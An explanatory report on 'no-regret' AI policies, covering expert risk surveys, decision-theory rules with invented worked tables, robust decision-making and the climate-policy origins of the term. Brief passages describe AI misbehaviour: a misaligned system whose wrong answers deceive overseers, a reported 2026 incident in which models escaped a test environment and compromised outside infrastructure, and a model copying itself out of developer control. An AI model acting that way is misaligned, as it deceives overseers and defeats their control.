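# No-regret AI policies and how well they hold up across different AI risks

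## What a no-regret AI policy is

A no-regret AI policy is a measure that should do at least as well as inaction, whichever AI risk turns out to be the largest. The usual examples are a rule requiring AI companies to disclose how they manage risk, a channel for reporting incidents, and a government office whose staff can test advanced systems and understand the results. Supporters want governments to act before anyone has settled which warning about AI is right.

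Experts differ on which AI risks worry them most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. When each expert chose the three most worrying risks, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Power centralization was chosen by 23.5%, disinformation by 22.1% and "dangerous capabilities" by 21.6%. (Random picking would have given every risk 12.5%.) Saeri and colleagues concede that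 people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their peers, so the probability estimates may be too high, but this bias gives less reason to doubt that experts disagree about which risks are most worrying.

People who disagree about what could cause an AI catastrophe soon disagree about policy too. Someone who fears that terrorists will use a capable model wants fewer people to have access to it, while someone who fears that a handful of executives or officials will have sole control of it may want more people to have access. A third person, who fears the model itself, may think access is the wrong thing to argue about. If a legislature can't act until one of these views prevails, it won't act for a long time.

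### Four sources of risk

A threat model is an account of where serious harm would come from and by what steps. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible harms into four areas by what drives them.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human overseers' checks even though the system knows, in a loose sense, that the answers are wrong. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In an accident, which Shah and colleagues call a mistake, nobody intends the harm and the system is unaware of it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line, unaware that the line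 needs maintenance, and cause a blackout.

Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives and power, and unlike accidents and misuse, it requires neither a faulty system nor a malicious user. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued for adding this perspective when most analysts discussed only accidents and misuse. One of its examples is nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it much easier for one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state can no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack. In a crisis, it then has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself and all the software on both sides works as designed.

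Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest telling the cases apart by asking whether the risk would have gone away if one person had behaved differently. It largely would have if that person were a would-be bomber or a careless engineer. A structural risk would stay about the same, so the remedy has to change many people's behaviour at once, through laws, institutions or shared norms.

Some real cases don't fit neatly into one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off, under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Power concentration, in which a small group in a company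 or government uses AI to gain or keep control without the normal checks, is even harder to classify. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use against the developer's intent, which excludes misuse by the developer's own leaders. They define structural risks as harms that no single person could have prevented by acting differently, which excludes a power grab that a would-be autocrat could simply decide against. They acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. This report counts any deliberate use of AI to do harm as misuse, including by developers and heads of government, and treats the slower drift of control towards whoever owns the best systems as a structural risk.

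### No-regret, low-regret and option-preserving measures

Taken literally, a "no-regret" policy must do at least as well as inaction whichever of these risks dominates. Fixing known security holes in hospitals and power stations comes close, because it protects against hackers using AI, misaligned AI systems, and ordinary criminals. Few policies meet this standard, because almost all of them take money or attention, and there is nearly always some future in which they bring no benefit.

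Most of what people call no-regret is really low-regret: it may prove unnecessary under some assumptions, but at small cost. If a law makes developers send their safety test results to a government office, and AI then turns out to be harmless, the country has lost some staff time. (Decision theorists use "regret" in a narrower sense, for the gap between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded, and by that standard a measure can beat inaction and still leave a great deal to regret.)

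The benefit of an option-preserving measure depends on a later decision. A government that hires fifty machine-learning specialists makes nobody safer on the day they start, but it gains the ability to act competently if it must. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators cannot reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do, and that by the time they understand, it may be too late to intervene. Similarly, closing a border does the most good before a disease has spread, when the evidence is thinnest. An agency that starts recruiting only once the evidence is in has missed its best chance to act. The weakness of such measures is that they help only if somebody uses the options they preserve, in time and with reasonable judgement.

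A bridging measure is one that people with different threat models can each support for their own reasons. Those people may all be wrong, so a law can be a bridging measure and still be useless.

Most discussions of no-regret AI policy include the same five candidates. Developer disclosure requires companies to publish or report how they assess and control risk; *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers begin with such requirements. Incident reporting obliges or encourages companies to disclose when a system has caused harm or nearly done so. Government expertise means hiring and keeping people who understand the technology. Model testing means probing a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, ideally before release. Weight security means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can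 run the model. It is the only one of the five that blocks a route to harm without any further decision, since the others provide information or people who can use it.

### The case for radical optionality

The fullest recent statement of the argument comes from Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

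1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology of that power, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
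4. Building institutions able to provide the oversight takes years, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will be too late.

If all four hold, governments should prepare to regulate AI but not yet regulate it heavily. Winter and Bullock reject strict licensing now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and laws are hard to undo. They also reject leaving everything to the market, arguing that nobody would do that with nuclear weapons. Their programme covers all five usual candidates and adds protection for whistleblowers, better sharing of information between agencies and allied governments, and legal definitions that a regulator can update. They also want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them.

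Winter and Bullock say that the burden on companies would be "negligible". They estimate that a reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Whistleblower protection requires a company to do almost nothing except refrain from punishing people, though it might have to fend off a few more frivolous lawsuits. Companies would give sensitive details to a government office in confidence, so they wouldn't have to publish trade secrets. The claim is weaker for outside audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are "not quite as light-touch".

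Taxpayers bear the cost instead. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be ready to spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on this kind of capacity. They write that even if the money has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some good effect on so large a transition would justify the cost a thousand times over.

For a programme with a 5% chance of working to have an expected benefit 1,000 times its cost, its benefit when it works must be 20,000 times its cost. A $1 billion programme would have to be worth $20 trillion when it worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a good transition is worth $1,000 trillion more than a bad one, and that the programme, when it works, raises the odds of a good one by a tenth of a percentage point. It is then worth $1 trillion when it works and $50 billion in expectation, or 50 times its cost. That return would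 justify spending far more than governments spend today, but they would still need to weigh the costs and benefits of each measure. The return depends on how much each measure shifts the odds, which Winter and Bullock do not estimate, and the hundredth specialist will presumably shift them less than the first. Political capital is also scarcer than money, since a legislator who uses it on one bill has less for the next.

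Winter and Bullock also concede that if AI progress stalls, their policies would be mostly redundant. That makes the programme low-regret for companies but potentially quite expensive for the public. Whether the public should mind the expense depends on the first assumption, which Winter and Bullock do not defend.

CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a more modest case that does not depend on AI causing a new industrial revolution. Its blog post argues that AI already poses growing national security risks and that comprehensive legislation may be years away, so it recommends "relatively light-touch, low-cost measures" with little downside. The US government would share intelligence about cyber threats with AI companies, promote transparency about their most advanced systems, and help develop best practices for managing risk. Officials could do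 much of this under their existing powers and budgets. For example, the government's AI testing centre (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) would bring companies and outside experts together to agree on what a sound risk assessment looks like.

The two lists share a good deal, including whistleblower protection and government testing. But if the worry proves exaggerated, a country that followed CSET would have lost little, while one that had spent almost without limit might have lost a lot. Some of what CSET proposes is more demanding. If companies don't volunteer the information, its post suggests a law requiring them to disclose how they train their models to behave and who has access to the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking, that could help individuals consolidate power. Such a law would be useful to anyone worried about power concentration, but a company with a secret government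 contract might find it burdensome.

### Four claims in one

People who call a policy "no-regret" are usually making four claims: that it helps under every threat model, costs little, attracts broader support than more ambitious policies, and does enough. Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, come nearest to testing, across several risks, the claim that a measure helps under every threat model. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and bias. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information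 would help. The range was 62% to 87% for independent audits before release and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. This is decent evidence that some measures work broadly. But the survey did not cover misalignment or races between developers, and the experts were giving opinions on measures they were asked to imagine as legally binding, well executed and competently supervised. A measure can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm.

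Whether a measure is low-cost often depends on the version. Winter and Bullock's version of weight security relies on voluntary federal standards, perhaps with compliance as a condition of government contracts, so it is cheap for a company that does not want the contracts. Security that could keep out a major state's intelligence service would cost much more. CSET notes that even developing the option to secure some weights at that level could take years, because people whom the company has no reason to trust constantly use the models. This stronger version might help against several risks and have wide support, but it would still be expensive.

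Broad support can partly be documented. *The Elite Eight*, a 2025 list from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, includes a call for the United States to keep supporting national security testing. The call came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Agreement in principle is not enough to pass a law, however. Winter and Bullock observe that hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing, but that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for a federal evaluation regime never had a serious chance. The reporting rule that involved an occasional email also failed. Companies accepted the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the legal power behind it, and the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

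The claim that supporters of such measures make least often is that they are enough. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, claims only that the programme beats the status quo under most worldviews, and grants that people who favour strict regulation will find it insufficient. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave a second set of estimates, for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risk. Their average probability of catastrophe from competition between developers or states fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%, and from misalignment by eight, to 9%. The estimate for power centralization fell from 18% to 11%, and for weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. Nobody told the experts which measures to imagine, so these reductions cannot be attributed to disclosure rules or testing in particular. Still,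 by their estimates, such efforts would roughly halve several of the largest risks, but leave a chance of catastrophe that few other industries would be allowed to run.

An incident from July 2026 shows the gap. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the European Union's AI Office. The disclosure served the purpose of incident reporting by informing regulators of what had happened, but it came after the models had broken in.

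## How regret and robustness are calculated

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when nobody knows which threat model is right, and these rules often lead to different choices. One of them uses regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available.

### Regret and the rules for choosing

The calculation needs a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a number V(a, s) for how good the outcome is if the government picks option a and the state turns out to be s. Here each state is a different AI risk proving to be the largest. The regret of option a in state s is

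R(a, s) = [max over b of V(b, s)] − V(a, s)

The regret of option a in a given state is what the best option for that state yields minus what a yields. If the best option yields 40 and the government's choice yields 10, the regret is 30. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the government picked the best option for that state.

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the idea of regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and examined it at length in *The Foundations of Statistics* (second edition 1972, first published 1954). He avoided the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion", and wrote "loss" instead. He worried that readers would assume the decision-maker eventually learns how large the regret was. A government often won't learn this, because it sees only the results of the policy it chose.

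The least controversial rule is dominance. One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The economist Charles Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that when people have no probabilities to go on, the only rule they must all accept is never to choose an option that another one dominates. Usually several options survive this test. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the choice among the survivors as the fundamentally hard part, and sets out three common rules for making it:

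- Expected value: multiply each outcome by the probability of its state, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total.
- Maximin: find each option's worst outcome, and pick the option whose worst outcome is best.
- Minimax regret: find each option's largest regret across all states, and pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Savage distinguishes maximin from minimax regret, which are easy to confuse, with the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. The man can buy a new ladder, at a cost of 1, or climb the old one, in which case he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin he should buy a new ladder, and Savage objects that no test of the old one, however favourable, would change this. Suppose a free test is wrong 5% of the time. If the man relies on it and the ladder is defective, he loses 1.45 on average, which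 is slightly worse than the certain loss of 1 from buying a new one, so under maximin he should ignore the test. Under minimax regret he should use it, because his largest average regret is then 0.45, compared with 2 if he always buys a new ladder. By the same logic, a government that followed maximin could find testing AI models worthless.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented and are not estimates. Each one is a policy's benefit over inaction, in arbitrary units, if the risk at the top of the column proves to be the largest. The package combines disclosure rules with more government expertise. Under central control, the state takes over advanced AI development. Under open release, anyone can download and run the most capable models.

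| Benefit over inaction (invented) | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and capacity package | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Centralised state control | 40 | 50 | −40 | −40 |
| Wide open release | −10 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best possible results are 40 under misalignment, 50 under misuse and 40 under power concentration. An option's regret under each risk is the best result in that column minus the option's own result.

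| Regret | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and capacity package | 30 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Centralised state control | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wide open release | 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Inaction | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Minimax regret picks the package, and so does maximin. Dominance eliminates only inaction, which the package beats in every column.

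The package therefore counts as a no-regret measure in the policy sense, but its regret is at least 30 in every state. It provides a quarter of the achievable benefit if misalignment or power concentration dominates, and 30% if misuse does, so anyone who knew which risk would dominate would choose a different option. To have no regret in the decision theorist's sense, an option would have to be the best available in every state.

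Savage thought people would accept minimax regret mainly when the regret it leaves them with is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. The package's regret of 35 is well below 80 and 90, but not very far below the 50 for doing nothing, so the table is a rather weak case for the rule by his standard.

A fourth column could make maximin and minimax regret pick different policies. Suppose it covers a future in which AI ends in catastrophe whatever the government does, with results of −98 under central control, −99 under the package and −100 otherwise. Maximin now picks central control because its worst result is one point better, even though almost everything is lost in that future anyway. Minimax regret still picks the package. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this reliance on the worst state as a central objection to maximin. They show that if the outcomes in some states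 are always lower than in all the others, a rule can ignore those states and still satisfy the axioms from which John Milnor derived maximin in 1954.

### What probabilities add

Unlike maximin and minimax regret, expected value uses probabilities, and it often gives a different answer. If all three risks are equally likely to dominate, central control has the highest expected value, at 16.7, compared with 11.7 for the package and −3.3 for open release.

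More generally, let p be the probability that power concentration dominates, and let misalignment and misuse share the rest equally. The expected values are:

- Package: 12.5 − 2.5p
- Central control: 45 − 85p
- Open release: −25 + 65p

The package is the best option only if p is between about 0.39 and 0.56. Central control is better below that range, and open release is better above it. Defending the package as the best choice, and not just as better than inaction, therefore requires believing that power concentration is roughly as likely to dominate as the other two risks combined.

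People turn to minimax regret because they can't agree on probabilities like these. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of forecasts of extreme harm from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100, the gap between a forecast of 0.1% and one of 10%. Averaging those two forecasts gives about 5%, which neither forecaster believes.

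But ignoring probabilities can lead to poor choices when people have some idea of what they are. In the 1954 edition of his book, Savage imagined an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. He thought betting against this was a very sound investment, yet the minimax-regret choice is to toss a coin. Someone who gives power concentration only a 5% chance of dominating would expect about 41 from central control and 12 from the package. The package would still be the minimax-regret choice, even though choosing it lowers the expected result by 28. By 1971 Savage had lost most of his faith in the approach. His preface to the second edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

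(The coin toss is part of Savage's theory, which lets people choose by lottery. In the table, a lottery with a one in seventeen chance of central control, and the package otherwise, would cut the largest average regret from 35 to about 33. No legislature would choose a regime for AI that way, so the other calculations here leave lotteries out.)

Manski does not recommend a single rule. He thinks an analyst should remove the options that others dominate, show what each rule implies for the rest, and leave the choice to the decision maker. This seems sensible for AI policy. If a measure comes out best under only one rule, its supporters should say which rule they are using.

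### Disagreement within a group

Savage also applied the method to groups, and this version fits the AI debate better. The members share the same values but disagree about the facts, as a jury might. Each member uses their own probabilities to calculate how much worse each option is than the one they think best. The group then picks the option for which the largest of these personal regrets is smallest.

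Suppose three people are each certain that a different risk will dominate: misalignment for one, misuse for another, and power concentration for the third. Their regrets are then those in the table, and they settle on the package. The person who fears misuse thinks this choice gives up 35 points out of 50. Now suppose each person gives an 80% chance to the risk they fear most and 10% to each of the others. They still settle on the package, but its largest regret falls from 35 to 26 because each person now gives some weight to the others' worries.

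Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it gives one dissenter as much weight as ninety-nine people who agree. A group could instead minimise its members' average regret. If each member is certain of one risk, the calculation is the same as for expected value, with shares of people in place of probabilities. If equal numbers fear misalignment and misuse, the package has the lowest average regret only when between 39% and 56% of the group fear power concentration.

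He also saw that members might lie about their beliefs to pull the result their way, as companies and campaigners might well do at a legislative hearing. The assumption of shared values is doubtful here too, because some people would accept a good deal of state control in exchange for safety and others almost none, whatever they think the probabilities are.

### How an option nobody picks can change the choice

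Adding a fifth option to the table illustrates a well-known defect of minimax regret. The option is a global halt to advanced AI development, worth 100 if misalignment dominates and −60 if either of the other risks does.

| Regret with the halt included | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and capacity package | 90 | 35 | 30 | 90 |
| Centralised state control | 60 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
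| Wide open release | 110 | 90 | 0 | 110 |
| Inaction | 100 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Global halt | 0 | 110 | 100 | 110 |

The halt ties for the largest regret in the table, so minimax regret doesn't select it. But including it raises the best possible result under misalignment from 40 to 100, which adds 60 to every other option's regret in that column. The package's largest regret rises from 35 to 90, while central control's stays at 80. Minimax regret therefore switches from the package to central control, even though the results of both options are unchanged. The switch happens once the halt is worth more than 90 under misalignment.

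Maximin and expected value avoid this problem because they score each option without reference to the others. A new option can still win, but if it loses, the old ranking stands. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it lacks this property. In the passage Manski quotes, Chernoff says that "the presence of an undesirable strategy" should not affect the choice among the remaining ones. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. To show how absurd a violation can sound, Savage imagined a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese in the shop, he'll have a duck instead of a chicken. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the failure as very widespread when planners use regret.

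Manski disagrees, arguing that a government faces one actual list of options, so how it would have chosen from some other list doesn't matter. He notes that Chernoff relied on intuition and never showed that minimax regret leads to worse results. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he adds that the violation never causes anyone to choose a dominated option, though he acknowledges that some modern theorists, such as Ken Binmore, side with Chernoff.

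Savage replied that minimax regret is only a rule of thumb for when nobody can say which option is best. He also thought the behaviour was much less odd in a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available.

The economist Jörg Stoye has shown that minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of the principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. An extra option can change the choice among the others only if it would be strictly better than all of them in at least one state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller adds a plainly inferior product to make another look attractive. A lobbyist therefore couldn't change the result by adding a proposal that is never the best one.

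These replies are fairly convincing, but they leave a practical problem for AI policy. The halt changes the answer only because it would be the best option under misalignment, so the result depends heavily on whether a halt is really available. People who think the major powers could agree on one have to include it, while those who think this is a fantasy have to leave it out. The two groups will then disagree about whether to prefer the package or central control, even if they accept every number in the original table. They no longer need to argue about probabilities, but they do need to argue about whether a halt is feasible.

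All the alternatives have such problems too. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a decision rule should have and notes that none of the common rules satisfies all eight. His own variant of minimax regret satisfies all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions.

### Policies that can be combined

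The table treats its options as mutually exclusive, but real policies can often be combined. A government could adopt the package and also take control of AI development. If the benefits add up, this combination yields 50, 65 and −30, which is better than control alone in every column. The package plus open release yields 0, −25 and 50, which is better than open release alone. In that case, people who favour control and people who favour openness should both want the package, though they would disagree about what to add to it.

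The policies' benefits may not simply add up. A government that has hired specialists and knows what each company's systems can do would find it easier to seize those systems. If a would-be autocrat came to lead that government, the package might make power concentration worse.

A table for a single decision doesn't show that a government can also adopt the package now and decide about the rest later. If officials learned from the package in time which risk would dominate, they could add the option that suited that risk, for a total of 50, 65 or 50 and no regret. If they learned nothing useful, or didn't act on what they learned, the total would be at most 10, 15 or 10.

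### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making (RDM), a method associated with the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, is better suited to plans that change over time. Analysts who use it don't start by asking which future is most likely. They take a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail. The work usually goes like this:

1. Write down the candidate plans, the things nobody is sure about, and what would count as failure.
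2. Use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds of plausible futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Look for what the failures have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those conditions, often by naming a warning sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears.
5. Run the revised plans again and compare what each one gives up.

Suppose the disclosure and capacity package costs 2 points to run and brings a benefit only if officials act on what they learn. The figures of 10, 15 and 10 are then benefits of 12, 17 and 12 minus that cost, and they assume that officials always act. An analyst would vary that assumption. If misalignment or power concentration dominates, the package does worse than inaction when the chance of officials acting is below about 17%. If misuse dominates, the threshold is about 12%. The package is therefore no-regret only if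 officials are likely enough to act, a condition missing from the original table. The obvious revision is to commit officials in advance to particular responses, and then to test whether the commitment would survive pressure from companies or a change of minister.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM for AI. Mengesha argues that plans built on a single forecast tend to fail because people either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it and turn out to be wrong. AI companies' safety policies set out the tests and safeguards required before release, but they say little about what companies, governments and infrastructure operators should do together if prevention fails. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how serious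 the situation was.

To remedy this, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of such scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. Registry staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha concedes that organisations could still file detailed plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out.

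Mengesha argues for using RDM but does not carry out an RDM analysis. The paper contains no model, simulated futures or comparison of plans, so it gives no evidence about which AI policies are robust. A working registry would at least provide some of the information such an analysis needs, because it's hard to simulate a crisis without knowing how the main players would react.

RDM also requires a good deal of judgement. People have to choose the range of futures and decide what counts as failure, and the analysis can't reveal a weakness that appears only in futures they left out.

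### Regulating a developer who knows more

Koh and Sanguanmoo use "robust" in a sense closer to maximin. In their model, a developer works on a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and privately learns more about which as the work proceeds. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. For any given belief about the danger, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm. Development is irreversible. The regulator can tax or subsidise each level of development, and wants the scheme with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn.

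Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple scheme achieves this. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and no further tax as work continues, until it reaches a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer will stop if it becomes pessimistic enough, and the more cautious regulator would want the same. The limit guards against what they call weak optimism, where each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, enough to carry on but not enough to satisfy a regulator who held the same belief. If the regulator relies on a tax that rises steadily with development and sets no limit, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

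In this model, where the uncertainty is about what a better-informed developer will find, the robust policy includes a hard cap on development. This matters for the argument about no-regret measures because people often assume that a government that is very unsure about AI should begin with light measures. Minimax regret does favour the light package in the invented table.

The model offers some support for government expertise. If the regulator can learn too, the best limit rises or falls with the regulator's own assessment of the danger, so the regulator needs people who can make one. But the model assumes a single developer and a regulator who wants a good outcome for society, so it offers no guidance on races between developers or on a government that wants the technology for itself.

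### What a real table would need

Nobody could fill in a real version of the table today. The largest gap is in how much each measure would reduce a risk, which the expert surveys by Uuk and colleagues and by Saeri and colleagues don't show.

Climate economists can calculate regret more easily because they have models that link policies to temperatures and economic damage. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, used such a model to compare policies by minimax regret without deciding how much weight each climate forecast deserved. They could subtract one outcome from another because the modeling produced numerical estimates. No accepted model estimates how much a disclosure law would reduce the chance of an AI takeover.

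Regret also requires a common scale for very different harms. To compare a regret of 35 under misuse with one of 80 under power concentration, somebody has to decide how many deaths in an engineered pandemic are as bad as the end of free elections. That decision can change which policy minimax regret picks. If every number in the misuse column of the original table were two and a half times as large, the package's largest regret would be 87.5, and the pick would be central control.

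The columns are a simplification too. More than one risk may turn out to be serious, and one may worsen another, as when a race between companies leads them to release a misaligned system. If each of three risks can be either serious or not, there are eight possible states, and the government needs an estimate for every option in each. The rows also need more detail, because a disclosure law with independent checks and large fines is a different option from one that lets companies describe themselves however they like.

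The weaker claim, that a measure beats inaction whichever risk dominates, is easier to check because it depends only on whether each number in the measure's row is positive. But a measure that costs anything has to do some good under every risk to stay above zero, and its supporters need to show how it would.

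## What no-regret measures achieved in climate policy

AI policy borrowed the term "no regrets" from the climate debate, where it first meant cutting greenhouse gas emissions in ways that would pay for themselves even if global warming proved harmless. It later also covered preparations for a warmer climate. The debate over these measures is more than thirty years old, so researchers have had time to check some of the promised savings against people's actual energy use.

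### Where the term came from

On 30 January 1989, ten days into George H. W. Bush's presidency, Secretary of State James Baker gave a speech in favour of "no regrets" action on global warming. *January 30, 1989*, a post about the speech on the blog All Our Yesterdays, describes this as doing things "that we would do anyway" and that have other benefits.

Baker's own officials sounded more urgent. In State Department briefing papers from February 1989, published in Wampler's *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (2015), they supported further research but warned that "the costs of inaction will be too high". Wampler writes that the administration later backed away from strong measures as business opposition grew.

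By February 1990 some European governments had set firm targets for freezing their carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Ties Action on Environment to Economics*. The Bush administration wanted clearer scientific evidence before making major long-term commitments. It preferred measures that were useful in their own right, an approach covering all greenhouse gases, and voluntary action without binding targets. Gray and Rivkin (1991) explained the administration's proposals in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*, published in *Foreign Policy*.

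The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific advisory body on the subject, defined the term more exactly in its Second Assessment Report of 1995. Its *Summary for Policymakers* on economic and social questions defines a no-regrets measure as one whose benefits other than slowing climate change, such as lower energy costs and cleaner local air, equal or exceed its cost to society.

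Suppose insulating a house costs $1,000 and prevents $300 of climate damage. If the insulation also saves $1,100 of fuel, it is a no-regrets measure. If it saves only $900 of fuel, it is not a no-regrets measure, but it is still worth doing because its total benefits are $1,200. A government that adopts only no-regrets measures will turn down some good ones. The IPCC gave the likely damage from climate change, aversion to risk and the precautionary principle as reasons to go beyond no-regrets measures.

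### How much could countries cut for nothing?

The IPCC reported that, despite other disagreements, experts agreed countries could raise energy efficiency by perhaps 10% to 30% above existing trends over two to three decades at no net cost, or even at a profit. Emissions would not necessarily fall by the same proportion. The most optimistic estimates of emissions cuts came from "bottom-up" studies, which add up the costs of particular technologies. They found that developed countries could cut emissions by 20% over the same period at negligible or negative cost.

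"Top-down" studies, which model the whole economy, gave less favorable estimates. Most put the annual effect of holding emissions at 1990 levels between a gain of 0.5% of GDP and a loss of 2%, or between a $60 billion gain and a $240 billion loss for the developed countries together. The two kinds of study differed partly because they made different assumptions about how many free savings were still available.

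Phasing out fuel subsidies looked especially promising because several studies suggested that it could cut global emissions by 4% to 18% while raising real incomes. But governments often keep such subsidies to help particular groups. Removing them can leave some voters worse off even if it makes the country richer overall, and the IPCC acknowledged that it may be difficult.

According to the IPCC, many seemingly free savings remained available because markets and institutions work imperfectly. For example, a landlord has little reason to pay for insulation when the tenant pays the heating bill. The size of the no-regrets potential therefore depended on how common such obstacles were and how cheaply governments could remove them. The IPCC noted that many evaluations of efficiency programmes had found benefits larger than costs.

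A less encouraging explanation is that the savings were smaller than engineers predicted, or that achieving them involved costs the engineers left out.

### A field experiment in Michigan

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested the predictions on the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy-efficiency programme in the United States. The programme gives low-income families free insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces. Before the work starts, an auditor enters details of the house into a computer model, and the programme pays only for measures whose predicted energy savings at least equal their cost.

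The researchers couldn't deny eligible families a federal benefit, so they randomly chose which families to encourage to apply. Roughly a quarter of about 30,000 Michigan households were assigned to receive home visits, phone calls and help with the paperwork. About 6% of this group had their homes weatherised, compared with less than 1% of the others. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference in their average energy use should come from the extra weatherised homes, which made up about 5% of the encouraged group. If the encouraged group used 1% less energy on average, those extra homes must have used about 20% less on average.

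The estimated saving was about 20%, or $233 a year. That matters to a poor family, but the model had predicted energy savings more than three times as large. The improvements cost an average of $4,585 upfront, while the savings over their lifetime had a present value of about $1,400 to $3,500, depending on the discount rate and how long the improvements lasted.

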